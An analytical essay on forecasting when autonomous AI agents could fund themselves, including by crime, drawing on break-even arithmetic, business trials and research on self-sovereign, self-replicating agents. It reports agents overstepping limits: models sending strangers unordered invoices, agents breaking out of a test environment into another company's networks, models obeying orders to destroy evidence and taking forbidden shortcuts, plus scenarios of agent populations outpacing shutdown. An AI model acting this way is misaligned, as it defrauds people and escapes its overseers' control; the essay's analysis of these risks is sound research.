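# Forecasting When Autonomous AI Crime Could Pay for Itself

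## What self-financing means and where break-even lies

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, that works through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Running an agent costs money, mostly for computing, and at present a person or company pays. An agent that earned more than it cost to run could carry on without a sponsor, so cutting off its owner's payments would not stop it. Theft, fraud or extortion might bring in enough money sooner than honest work would. Researchers disagree about how close agents are to breaking even, and some doubt that it matters much as long as human criminals can run the same agents with their own money or stolen computing power.

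An agent is self-financing when its own earnings cover all its running costs over a stated period. Published results often leave out a large cost, and one profitable day proves very little about whether an agent can cover its costs over a longer period.

### What an agent uses up, and who pays for it

A chatbot, in the strict sense, takes one question and returns one answer. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on AI in social science, describes such a system as stateless: it keeps no memory between exchanges, opens no files and runs no code. An agent does all three. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, lists four features of an agent: it keeps a persistent state, plans in several steps towards a user's goal, calls outside tools and services, and acts without human approval of each step. The same model can be used as a chatbot or an agent. *How are AI agents used?*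 (2026) notes that a system's autonomy depends on how someone has configured it, while its tools determine which actions it can take. Many products sold as chatbots now have some tools too, so the distinction has become less clear.

Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and they charge for both input and output. At every step, an agent typically sends the model the whole history of the job so far, including the files it has opened and the results of earlier commands. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 100 steps, the job has produced 100,000 tokens of new material, but the model has processed about five million because it has reprocessed the earlier steps each time. Developers discount text that the model has processed recently, yet Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that input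 still dominated the cost. They ran eight models four times each on 500 real software repairs. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem.

Failed work also costs money, often more than successful work. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 repairs that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. The models were also poor at predicting how many tokens a job would use. Their estimates were systematically too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, which is a handicap for any agent that has to choose which jobs are worth taking.

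It is less clear how much the cost of one job varies. In the same experiments, the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a smaller spread of 1.34 times between reruns, though the two studies may not measure spread in the same way. The later study also found that a single trial run, costing eleven cents, predicted spending on other versions of the same task to within about 36%. Costs may therefore be fairly predictable for an agent that repeats one kind of job, and much less so for one that takes any job available.

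For now these bills go to people and companies, who pay for the tokens whether or not the task succeeds. Stan (2026), in *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled*, described Uber, Microsoft and Priceline scrambling to control their bills. An agent could not easily take over the payments because, as Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy*, current agents have no legal identity, cannot hold assets and cannot receive payments directly. A cryptocurrency wallet partly gets around this, since an agent that holds the keys controls the wallet without having to prove it is a person.

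### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put the threshold into a formula. An agent funds itself when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where both sides cover the same stretch of time, such as a day or a week. The terms are:

- E[R], expected revenue. R is everything the agent takes in during the period, and E[R] is its average over all the ways the period could turn out, each weighted by its probability.
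- C_inf, inference cost: the computing used each time the model produces output. The agent may pay a developer by the token or pay for the processors that run a model of its own.
- C_tool, the cost of outside tools and services, such as a paid search service or a second model.
- C_cloud, rented servers and storage.
- C_tx, transaction cost, which in the paper means the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
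- C_retry, the cost of failures and repeated attempts.

The right-hand side is the total operating cost. Its terms overlap somewhat, because a wasted model call is both inference and retry, and the paper mentions paid access to language models under both tools and inference. Anyone using the formula therefore has to take care to count each dollar only once. The formula has no term for wages, rent, stock or advertising. A purely digital agent can do without the first three, but it still has to find customers, so advertising would have to go under tools or get its own term.

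A lawful example shows how the condition works. An agent attempts twenty small jobs a day. Each attempt costs $1, including everything on the right-hand side, so the agent spends $20 a day. A customer pays $15 for a success and nothing for a failure. At a 5% success rate, one job a day succeeds on average, so the agent takes in $15 and loses $5. At 10%, it takes in $30 and gains $10. If the success rate stays at 5% but the cost of each attempt halves, the agent takes in $15, spends $10 and gains $5.

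An agent breaks even when its success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the revenue from a success, which here is 1/15, or about 6.7%. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time needs a sponsor and one that succeeds 8% of the time does not, though the two would look much alike to an observer because both fail at nearly everything. The date when agents become self-financing is hard to forecast partly because a modest gain in reliability or a modest fall in the cost of an attempt can move an agent past break-even.

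The averages hide a good deal of luck. If each job succeeds or fails independently of the others, the days turn out like this:

| Success rate | Cost per attempt | Average result per day | Days that end in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.00 | −$5 | 26% |
| 10% | $1.00 | +$10 | 61% |
| 5% | $0.50 | +$5 | 64% |

The agent in the top row loses money on average, but it still finishes about one day in four ahead. Over a 30-day month, its chance of at least covering its costs drops to about 4%. Bad luck can also bankrupt an agent that is profitable on average. The agent that succeeds 10% of the time has roughly a 28% chance of running out of money at some point if it starts with $20, and about a 0.2% chance if it starts with $100. An agent that meets the condition on average therefore still needs a reserve to keep going, and somebody has to supply the first one.

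Delays in payment further increase the reserve an agent needs. *TokenBank* (2026), a proposal for financial services for agents, notes that an agent may have to pay for its model before its customers pay. If customers in the example paid after two weeks, the agent would need $280 before receiving any money. The extra cost of failure that Bai and colleagues measured also reduces profit. If a failed attempt cost $1.50 and a success still cost $1, the 10% agent's daily gain would shrink from $10 to $1.

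Real agents have so far had much larger bills than this one. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a start-up gave seven leading models a computer and $300 each, told them to make as much money as they could, and let them run for 72 hours. They spent about $2,800 on inference and $360 on purchases, and earned nothing. Inference came to about $133 per agent per day, even though nearly all of the agents were idle most of the time. Each agent would have needed about nine successful $15 jobs a day to cover inference alone. In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one agent used 320.7 million input tokens in 24 hours and lost $447, again with no new revenue.

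Inference can cost as much as a business earns, even when the business has customers. Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real shops and machines, has had an agent called Mona running a Stockholm café with human staff since April 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported $5,700 in sales in the first weeks against more than $16,000 spent, some of it on setup. By November, setup costs no longer explained all of the losses. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, wrote that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of them the token bill alone matched or exceeded revenue. On those days the café would have failed the condition even if it had paid no rent or wages.

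### Four levels of independence

Break-even is one step in a longer progression. Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for a system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending its own resources, without ongoing human involvement. Such a system must work without live supervision, fund itself, be able to move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and be able to change its methods when conditions change. Qu and colleagues define four levels that add these properties step by step.

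A Level 1 system, or tool-assisted agent, may carry out long and complicated tasks, but a human sponsor provides its accounts, computing and means of payment. The sponsor can shut the system down by stopping the program or revoking its credentials.

An agent becomes economically self-sustained (Level 2) when it controls its own funds, can buy the services it needs, and meets the break-even condition. It is still tied to a particular host or account, so a hosting company can disable it by closing the account, however much money it has.

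A Level 3 agent, which the paper calls replication-persistent, can pay for a new server, move its files, keys and memory to it, and resume work without human help. The agent then survives as a line of copies rather than a single installation, as long as new copies appear faster than defenders shut down old ones.

A Level 4 agent, the fully self-sovereign agent, can also revise its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes, and undo the ones that fail. Platforms change their rules and profitable opportunities disappear, so an agent with one fixed way of earning would probably fall back below break-even eventually.

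These levels measure how much an agent depends on a sponsor, which is separate from how autonomously it works. *ASTELD* applies a five-step autonomy scale to OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, and finds that its design allows operation up to the fourth step, where the agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from end to end. An OpenClaw agent whose user pays for everything is still at Level 1 on Qu's ladder. Profit alone would not move it up, because if an agent runs a profitable shop with a bank account and card in someone else's name, that person can still stop it.

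The order of the rungs is also open to doubt. Qu and colleagues put earning before copying because, in their account, the agent buys each new server with its own capital. But an agent running on machines it did not pay for could copy itself without ever having broken even.

### One sale, a solvent agent and a growing population

Forecasts of self-financing agents often conflate three events that could happen years apart: an agent completes a single profitable job, an agent covers its costs for months, and a population of such agents grows.

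Individual jobs have already made a profit. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test from December 2026, three of the strongest available models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 of capital per business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reported twelve sales worth $825.91 in all. One shop, which printed funeral programmes at a day's notice, made two sales for about $338 but finished $503 down, the worst result of the fifteen. All fifteen businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, and the true gap to break-even was wider because that figure excludes the cost of running the models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, because it had spent so little on advertising. A single sale is therefore almost no evidence of solvency, and the same caution applies to a test in which an agent finds a software flaw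 worth more than the search for it cost.

It is harder to show that an agent can cover its costs for months. The best lawful candidate is a modest business, a vending machine that Andon Labs runs at the San Francisco office of the AI developer Anthropic. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after a year, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, dates profitable operation by the best models to the end of 2025. It adds that the company's shop and café were still losing money under high rents and wages. A vending machine in a busy office has steady customers, few products and a host who wants the experiment to succeed. The agent would count as self-financing only if the profit also covered the cost of running the model.

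Simulated results are far better than any of these real accounts. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending business, GPT-6 Astra finishes with $15,514.70 on average. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), where agents trade coffee with one another for 90 simulated days, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged a net income of $15,925 on about $42 of model use, and GPT-6 Astra $14,369 on about $116. Inference is a trivial expense by those figures. But simulations come with a working market, and the real businesses mainly lacked buyers. All twelve sales in the December test came through paid advertisements, and the model that sold best turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

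A population of agents needs a surplus to grow, because the surplus has to pay for each new copy, and its size limits how fast the population can grow. If setting up a copy and giving it a reserve cost $100, the agent that gains $10 a day could afford one every ten days, and the agent that gains $5 a day could afford one every twenty. An agent at break-even could afford none. New copies would also have to appear faster than existing ones were shut down, and they would compete with one another for the same customers or victims, which would tend to reduce what each one earns.

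### Who stands behind the agent

The self-financing condition means different things for different operators. In a Level 1 system, a criminal uses an agent as a tool. He pays its bills, provides its accounts and keeps the proceeds. He needs the agent to add more to his income than it costs him, but not to support itself, because he can cover its losses in a bad month or do the difficult parts himself. AI-assisted crime could therefore grow a great deal without any agent becoming self-financing, and there would still be human operators for the police to arrest.

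An agent that someone releases and then abandons, which Qu and colleagues call "launch-and-detach", does have to meet the condition, because nobody will top up its wallet. The motives they suggest include profit, ideology, malice and experiment. They also sketch three ways the money might flow: each copy could keep its own earnings, all copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each could keep a private wallet and pass on to the developer part of any surplus above a set amount. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, and those two also leave a connection to a person. Passing on surplus would slow growth but would not move the break-even point. Legal systems now place liability on developers, deployers or operators, and Qu and colleagues expect that to become harder as copies multiply and drift from the original design.

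An agent that nobody meant to release might start with no wallet, reserve or account of its own. It would have to reach break-even from nothing or find computing that it did not have to pay for. Qu and colleagues say little about this case because they only analyse agents that pursue goals set by a developer and do not rewrite them. Both this agent and the abandoned one are rogue, in that no person or organisation controls them. The abandoned agent probably starts in a better position, since its maker could have given it money and a plan.

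Crime can also be unintended. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent given a harmless task may drift into illegal work if it pays better. Something similar happened in Bottleneck Labs' seven-model trial. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, told only to make as much money as it could, sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. None paid. Bottleneck Labs could stop the run and void the invoices because it still owned the computer and the accounts, and it did both.

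## The case that break-even is near

Qu and colleagues call agents that cover their own costs "not a distant hypothetical but a near-term possibility". Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, goes further in *On the Loose* (2026), calling their arrival "inevitable" and suggesting that today's best models may already have the necessary abilities. Alvin Ånestrand, who writes a blog of AI forecasts, worked out in May 2025 how these agents might multiply once they existed. None of these writers reports an agent that covers its costs today, so their case depends on the separate tasks agents can already do and on where costs are heading.

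### Parts that already exist

Qu and colleagues argue that a self-funding agent could be built with existing technology. Some sellers of model access and computing accept cryptocurrency, so an agent with a wallet could pay for both without a bank. Agents can already rent servers, install software on them and revise their own methods.

The evidence on earning is thinner. Qu and colleagues point to trading agents, agents that complete freelance projects, and one man's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They don't give the blog agent's costs, but they mention elsewhere that one model, MiniMax M2.5, costs roughly a dollar an hour to run. At that price, a week of continuous work would cost $168, leaving the blog agent $32 ahead before other expenses.

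The freelance evidence partly counts against Qu and colleagues. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, the agent they cite completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Newer models probably do better, but Qu and colleagues also list problems that they think larger models alone will not solve. Small early errors accumulate over a long job, and an agent that revises its own methods can break what used to work. They also complain that few tests measure revenue and cost together. The business trials by Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs have since begun to measure both, and the agents did poorly.

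Ball's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment and entered the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone knowing. Ball points out that the agents did not copy themselves or look for computing power elsewhere, so OpenAI could still have switched them off. OpenAI was also paying for them the whole time.

### Five objections and the replies

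Qu and colleagues answer five objections, and two of the answers are good. The first objection is about motive, since a developer who gives up control of an agent may also give up its income. They reply that suspended accounts and changed platform rules are a bigger threat to that income, so an agent that can move elsewhere is a safer source of it. They add that some people release things as experiments, as happened with Bitcoin and the World Wide Web. This second point is enough to answer the objection, because only one person has to be willing to release an agent. Ball has met several people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who say they intend to release swarms of such agents. Some think of it as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe.

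The case is weaker on profit. A developer who shares a wallet with the agent keeps the income, but the police can still find the developer. Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, as a partial example that already makes money. They concede that most such agents depend on one source of income, typically issuing a joke cryptocurrency, which a platform could end by changing its policies.

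Their reply on legal deterrence is similar. Liability deters an owner whom a court can identify, but an agent may outlast its owner's involvement, and people who act from malice or ideology may not care about the risk. This refutes the claim that law will stop every release, but does not address the law's effect on hosting companies, exchanges and payment firms, which a court can still reach after the owner has vanished.

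Another objection is that cloud providers, platforms and governments will keep such agents from lasting. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread across providers and countries, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is hard to reconcile with their own condition for survival, which is that new copies appear faster than defenders shut down old ones. If defenders are fast enough, the agent and its copies die out, so control can affect existence too. The outcome depends on these two rates, and the paper estimates neither.

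They concede the most on the objection that matters most for break-even, which is that self-sufficiency is too hard. They call the concern "valid near-term" but reply that an agent need not be good at everything or earn all the time. The arithmetic supports them. An agent that clears $10 on a working day and pays $2 a day for storage when idle, for example, can sit out five days for every one it works. But this requires idling to be cheap, and it was not for the mostly idle agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial. Their reply also includes no example of a trade in which an agent already makes a profit after all its costs.

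Instead, Qu and colleagues expect falling costs to bring more trades within reach. That would weaken the objection, but the prediction leaves out competition. An agent that spends $1 on each attempt and earns $15 from each success has to succeed 6.7% of the time to break even. Halving the cost lowers that to 3.3%. But computing gets cheaper for every rival too, and if competition then halves the price to $7.50, the agent needs 6.7% again. Ball expects something like this in online freelance work, where agents would bid prices down until the work provided only "subsistence".

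Crime may escape some of this pressure, since a victim's account holds just as much money when the thief's costs fall. Thieves can still compete for the same victims, and cheaper computing also helps defenders. Even so, falling costs probably help criminal agents more reliably than honest ones, which is one reason to take seriously the claim that criminal agents will break even first.

The last objection is that self-funding agents will be too rare to matter. Qu and colleagues reply that early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains all looked marginal at first. These precedents show that something rare can become important, but they were chosen from the cases where that happened. The comparison with malware also fails in one important respect, the cost of running each copy. Ball notes that large language models are nearly unique among software in costing real money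 to run, so each copy of a self-funding agent has to earn enough to cover its own costs, while a copy of a computer worm costs its maker almost nothing.

### From lawful income to crime

Qu and colleagues describe an agent that keeps the goal its developer gave it, such as steady revenue, but is free to change how it pursues that goal. It tries things, records what pays and does more of it. If spam or fraud pays better than honest work, the agent may move towards it without anyone having planned or approved the change. Their project page calls this "revenue-driven behavioral drift".

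They expect alignment training, which developers use to make models follow legal and ethical limits, to reduce this risk. A well-trained agent would not even consider some profitable options. They do not regard it as "a silver bullet", because the financial incentive persists for as long as the agent runs, and conditions may become different from those in training. Ball writes more bluntly that "alignment is no solution", since nobody can impose it on every AI company in the world.

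Experiments give the drift argument partial support. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post in a simulated market that rewarded popularity. Some of the memes contained slurs, fabricated claims or calls for harm. When an agent's survival in the market depended on hitting a target, harmful choices rose in all ten models, by about 15 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in the first round and did not grow, so "drift" may be the wrong word. Ethical agents finished higher overall in tournaments, which suggests that expecting to benefit may be enough for a model to choose harm. The experiment tested posting memes, which is very different from committing fraud.

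Telling an agent to make money is apparently not enough to cause misconduct. In *CoffeeBench*, agents told only to maximise net income showed no misconduct, and none messaged its direct rival. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models routine computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

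Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, found much the same in seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. They compared cases where the normal tool failed permanently with cases where it needed only a short wait. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario, permanent failure led to more use of a risky tool that the prompt warned against. Giving the model a reason for misconduct also had a strong effect, but raising the stakes had mixed effects.

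These results suggest that an agent may turn to illicit work because honest work has failed, whether or not crime pays better, which is a different trigger from the one Qu and colleagues describe. Two agents in Bottleneck Labs' seven-model trial fit this explanation. The lab reports that Qwen 3.8 started invoicing strangers after email providers had blocked its messages, and that it called an uninvited invoice "a legitimate sales action" in its written reasoning. Grok 4.5 also ran into an email limit and then sent $81 in unsolicited invoices. Two agents in one trial are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, the agents most likely to turn to illicit work are the ones stuck just below break-even. It would also support Ball's argument that banning all self-funding agents would close off lawful work and push them towards crime.

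How much alignment training helps depends on the model. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested agents in a scenario where a chief executive tells them to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 and Amazon's Nova 2 complied in all ten runs, and DeepSeek v3.2 refused once. The test measured obedience, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent would choose crime unprompted. But someone who wants to launch a criminal agent can pick an obedient model. Alignment training is therefore likely to do more to prevent accidental drift than deliberate misuse.

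### How a population could start and grow

Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) describes how events could unfold after the first capable agent appears. It branches off from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project. A developer releases an open-weight model that can copy itself from server to server, and then cannot recall it. Some people run the model carelessly. Others deliberately send it out to earn money, giving it some cryptocurrency to start with. The agents spend most of their earnings on more computing and pass some back to the people who launched them. Many turn to illegal methods. Governments hunt them down, but the agents become so numerous that removing them all would mean shutting most of the world's data centres.

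The open release gets around the developer's control, and the starting money solves the problem of an agent that has no reserve. Growth then depends on reinvestment. If each copy makes an average daily surplus s and spends a fraction f of it on new copies, if a new copy costs k, and if defenders shut down a fraction d of all copies each day, then the population grows each day by roughly

f × s / k − d

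If each agent earns a surplus of $10 a day, reinvests 80% of it, and pays $100 for each new copy, the population grows 8% a day without shutdowns and doubles in about nine days. If defenders remove 5% of copies a day, doubling takes about 23 days. If they remove 8%, growth stops. With no surplus, the population can only shrink unless sponsors keep paying for new copies. Starting money lets an agent survive longer, but it cannot turn a loss into a profit. Ånestrand's story therefore assumes break-even and describes what would follow.

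Ånestrand also expects the first wave of rogue agents to be fairly limited. In comments on the scenario, Ånestrand writes that rogue agents would trail the best closed models by a few months because open-weight models do, and that the computing power each copy needs would cap their numbers. A companion post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, describes the early rogue agents as "too dumb to be a major concern".

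### From possible to likely

Most of the replies by Qu and colleagues show that some obstacle does not rule out self-funding agents. They are a good answer to anyone who thinks such agents are impossible, but they don't show that such agents are likely soon. The best argument for that is the number of attempts. If each launch had a one in 1,000 chance of producing a self-funding agent, and 1,000 people each launched one, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. The replies about motive and law matter because they make a large number of attempts plausible.

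The calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently. If they fail for a shared reason, such as a lack of paying customers, making a thousand attempts is no better than making one. The real-money trials suggest a shared cause, because Bottleneck Labs' seven agents and Andon Labs' fifteen businesses all failed, mainly because they lacked buyers. But even if these 22 failures were independent, they would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. The trials also lasted only about three days each and involved ostensibly lawful businesses.

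Combining the abilities an agent needs is a separate difficulty. Suppose that earning, paying bills, moving between servers and adapting each have an independent 80% chance of working in any given month. All four would then work for six months in a row only about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 29% if each had a 95% chance. The abilities could therefore exist for years without producing a lasting agent, and a fairly small gain in reliability could then change that quickly. An agent that only had to earn and pay its bills would last six months about 7% of the time even at 80%, so break-even could arrive well before an agent that is hard to shut down.

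Qu and colleagues attach no date or probability to "near-term", which makes their claim hard to test. Ball says "probably soon", but allows for a future in which operating independently "just isn't very profitable" and few such agents exist. The case would be much stronger with one example of an agent covering all its costs, including inference, in a narrow trade for several months. Trades that need no customers are the obvious place to look for one, which is why simulated thefts from smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), such as those in the SCONE-bench test, have attracted so much attention.

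## The case that agents will not support themselves soon

Agents may be too unreliable to pay their own way soon, even if they have most of the separate abilities they need and computing keeps getting cheaper. Well-paid work tends to be long, agents often fail at long work, and a failed attempt can cost more than a successful one. Qu and colleagues point out that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small mistake near the start can become an assumption behind everything that follows.

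An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches a mistake would finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would finish the 500-step job about 61% of the time. Halving the price of each step would not change these completion rates.

### The κ model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for this decline, based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. He suggested that an agent's risk of failure is the same in every hour of a task, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. An agent's T₅₀ is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Under Ord's rule, an agent with a T₅₀ of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

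Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve to the same data:

P(success) = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)^κ)

Here t is the length of the task and κ (kappa) describes how the risk of failure changes over time. When κ is 1, the formula reduces to Ord's rule. When κ is below 1, an agent that has not yet failed becomes less likely to fail with each hour it works. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The two curves fit the data about equally well, but Ord has said Hamilton is probably right.

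The κ model, an analysis of agent economics from February 2026, adds prices to Hamilton's curve. An agent that succeeds with probability P needs 1/P attempts on average, so the average computing cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by P. The base case has a T₅₀ of five hours, a κ of 0.70, and a computing cost of $17.60 for each hour a person would need to do the work. A person charges $150 an hour. The table shows the results for the base case, for computing at half the price, and for double the T₅₀.

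| Length of task | Chance of success | Computing cost per success | With computing at half price | With T₅₀ doubled | Price of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 38% | $370 | $180 | $250 | $1,200 |
| 40 hours | 5% | $13,700 | $6,900 | $4,400 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | 0.8% | $176,000 | $88,000 | $27,500 | $12,000 |

On the eight-hour task, cheaper computing helps more than better reliability. On tasks longer than about 20 hours, better reliability helps more, because the cost is proportional to the price of computing but has T₅₀ in its exponent. This is the best argument that reliability is the obstacle, and it applies only to long tasks.

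In the κ model, cheaper computing hardly matters for complex tasks. This is because the model includes the cost of paying people to check the output, which adds $30 per hour of work to every attempt, more than the computing itself. A company would pay for these checks, but a rogue agent could skip them, so the price of computing matters more to the agent than the model implies. Even so, cheaper computing would not make the 80-hour task profitable.

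The model's author has two reasons for expecting κ to stay near 0.70. First, in Hamilton's data, larger models fail less often overall, but the shape of the decline does not appear to improve with size. Second, current agents do not learn on the job. A person two weeks into a project has learned which approaches fail and has a better feel for the problem. An agent starts each step by reading a growing record of what it has done, but nothing it reads changes the underlying model. The author cites the AI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, who also see this as a basic limitation. If that is what keeps κ high, more scale will not lower it, and progress will require a different kind of system.

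The dates also assume that T₅₀ keeps doubling every seven months from five hours in February 2026. A month of work is 160 hours, or five doublings, so agents would have a 50% chance of completing a month-long plan by January 2029. The self-funding scenario involves a pair of agents, one doing paid jobs and the other checking them. The pair could support itself with week-long jobs, but setting up the business counts as a month-long plan, which would have a 16% chance of success by late 2027. Ten independent attempts would then have an 83% chance of producing at least one working business, which would earn $2–3 million a year by the model's estimate. The best-developed argument for delay therefore still allows for self-funding agents within about a year of December 2026.

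### How firm is κ?

The evidence that κ does not improve with scale is weak. Hamilton had only a few models and wide margins of error, and weaker models failed too quickly to give reliable estimates. Hamilton warned against making too much of the pattern.

A low κ may also reflect the mix of tasks rather than a property of the model. An agent that learns nothing during a job has a constant risk of failure within each task. If half its tasks are hard, with a T₅₀ of two hours, and half are easy, with a T₅₀ of 20 hours, it completes about half of the five-hour tasks and a quarter of the 20-hour ones. Ord's rule would predict about 7% for the 20-hour tasks. A curve drawn through the two results has a κ of about 0.5, even though the agent learned nothing. κ could therefore change when the tasks change. The low human figure may partly mean that some people already knew how to do what they were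 asked.

κ also matters less as agents improve. When T₅₀ is 40 hours, an agent with a κ of 0.70 completes a month-long plan 16% of the time, and one with the human κ of 0.37 completes it 31% of the time. Doubling T₅₀ to 80 hours and leaving κ alone gives 32%. By then, the whole difference between machine and human κ is worth about seven months of progress on the trend the model assumes. When T₅₀ is only five hours, κ makes a far larger difference, since the same change lifts the odds from about 0.04% to 8%.

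A more practical objection is that an agent can divide long work into pieces. The author argues that this makes things worse. If ten fresh agents each take 16 hours of a month-long plan and all must succeed the first time, the plan works only 2.6% of the time, even with a T₅₀ of 40 hours. But if an agent can tell whether each piece worked and repeat any that failed, then under the same model the ten pieces take about 230 hours in total and almost always get done. Errors build up over long work only when nobody notices them, so the strength of this objection depends largely on whether agents can judge their own results.

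### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, including animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The typical project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

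Accumulated errors do not seem to explain the remaining failures. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. No value of κ fits that pattern, because Hamilton's formula requires near-certain success on very short tasks. Agents finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours, yet could not do some quick jobs at all, such as transcribing music. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports poor quality in 46% of the earlier failures it analyzed and incomplete work in 36%. Inconsistency between files, the problem that most resembles accumulated error, affected 15%.

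This weakens the κ model but does not make the agents more reliable. It also means that retries help them less than the model predicts. The model treats each retry as independent, but an agent that lacks a skill will fail again at the same price.

The index also allows a rough estimate of income. Scale Labs gives an average project value of $632.60. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Dividing the cap by the average value gives the success rate an agent would need to break even if it spent the full amount on every project.

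| Model | Success rate | Spending cap | Expected income per attempt | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 | 7.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | 23.7% |

Opus 4.8 makes a small profit, and the most capable model loses the most. Actual spending was probably lower, because the testers chose caps that most projects would not reach. But the assumption about income favors the agents. Half the projects were worth $200 or less, and if agents succeed mainly at the lower-paying ones, the success rate they need to break even is several times higher. At $200 a project, Opus 4.8 would need to succeed 25% of the time and Fable 5 75% of the time.

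The larger omission is that the index leaves out projects that require dealing with clients, and every agent starts with a clear brief and a job already secured. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could do a whole job. An agent at the level of Opus 4.8 would deliver unacceptable work to eleven clients out of twelve, and it is hard to see how it would find more clients with that record.

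A second agent could check the work before delivery, as in the κ model. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. The judge caught more than 80% of the bad work, but there were 15 bad projects for every good one, so even if it passed every good project, about two-thirds of what it passed was bad. If half the projects had been good, about nine in ten of those the same judge passed would have been good. Checking therefore helps most once an agent is fairly reliable, and improving the agent could raise the quality of what clients receive very quickly.

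Tests of office work show a similar gap between doing much of a job and doing all of it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models their research organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including their successors, and found that none met the standard expected of an employee. A freelancer who delivers two-thirds of a job may not get paid, even though that much work may save an employer a lot of time.

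### Running a business

Simulated businesses give the strongest evidence against the idea that agents lose track of their task over long periods. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages over a simulated year. Andon Labs reports that the top models keep working at a steady rate throughout. The benchmark gives them tools for notes and reminders, which may partly make up for their limited memory.

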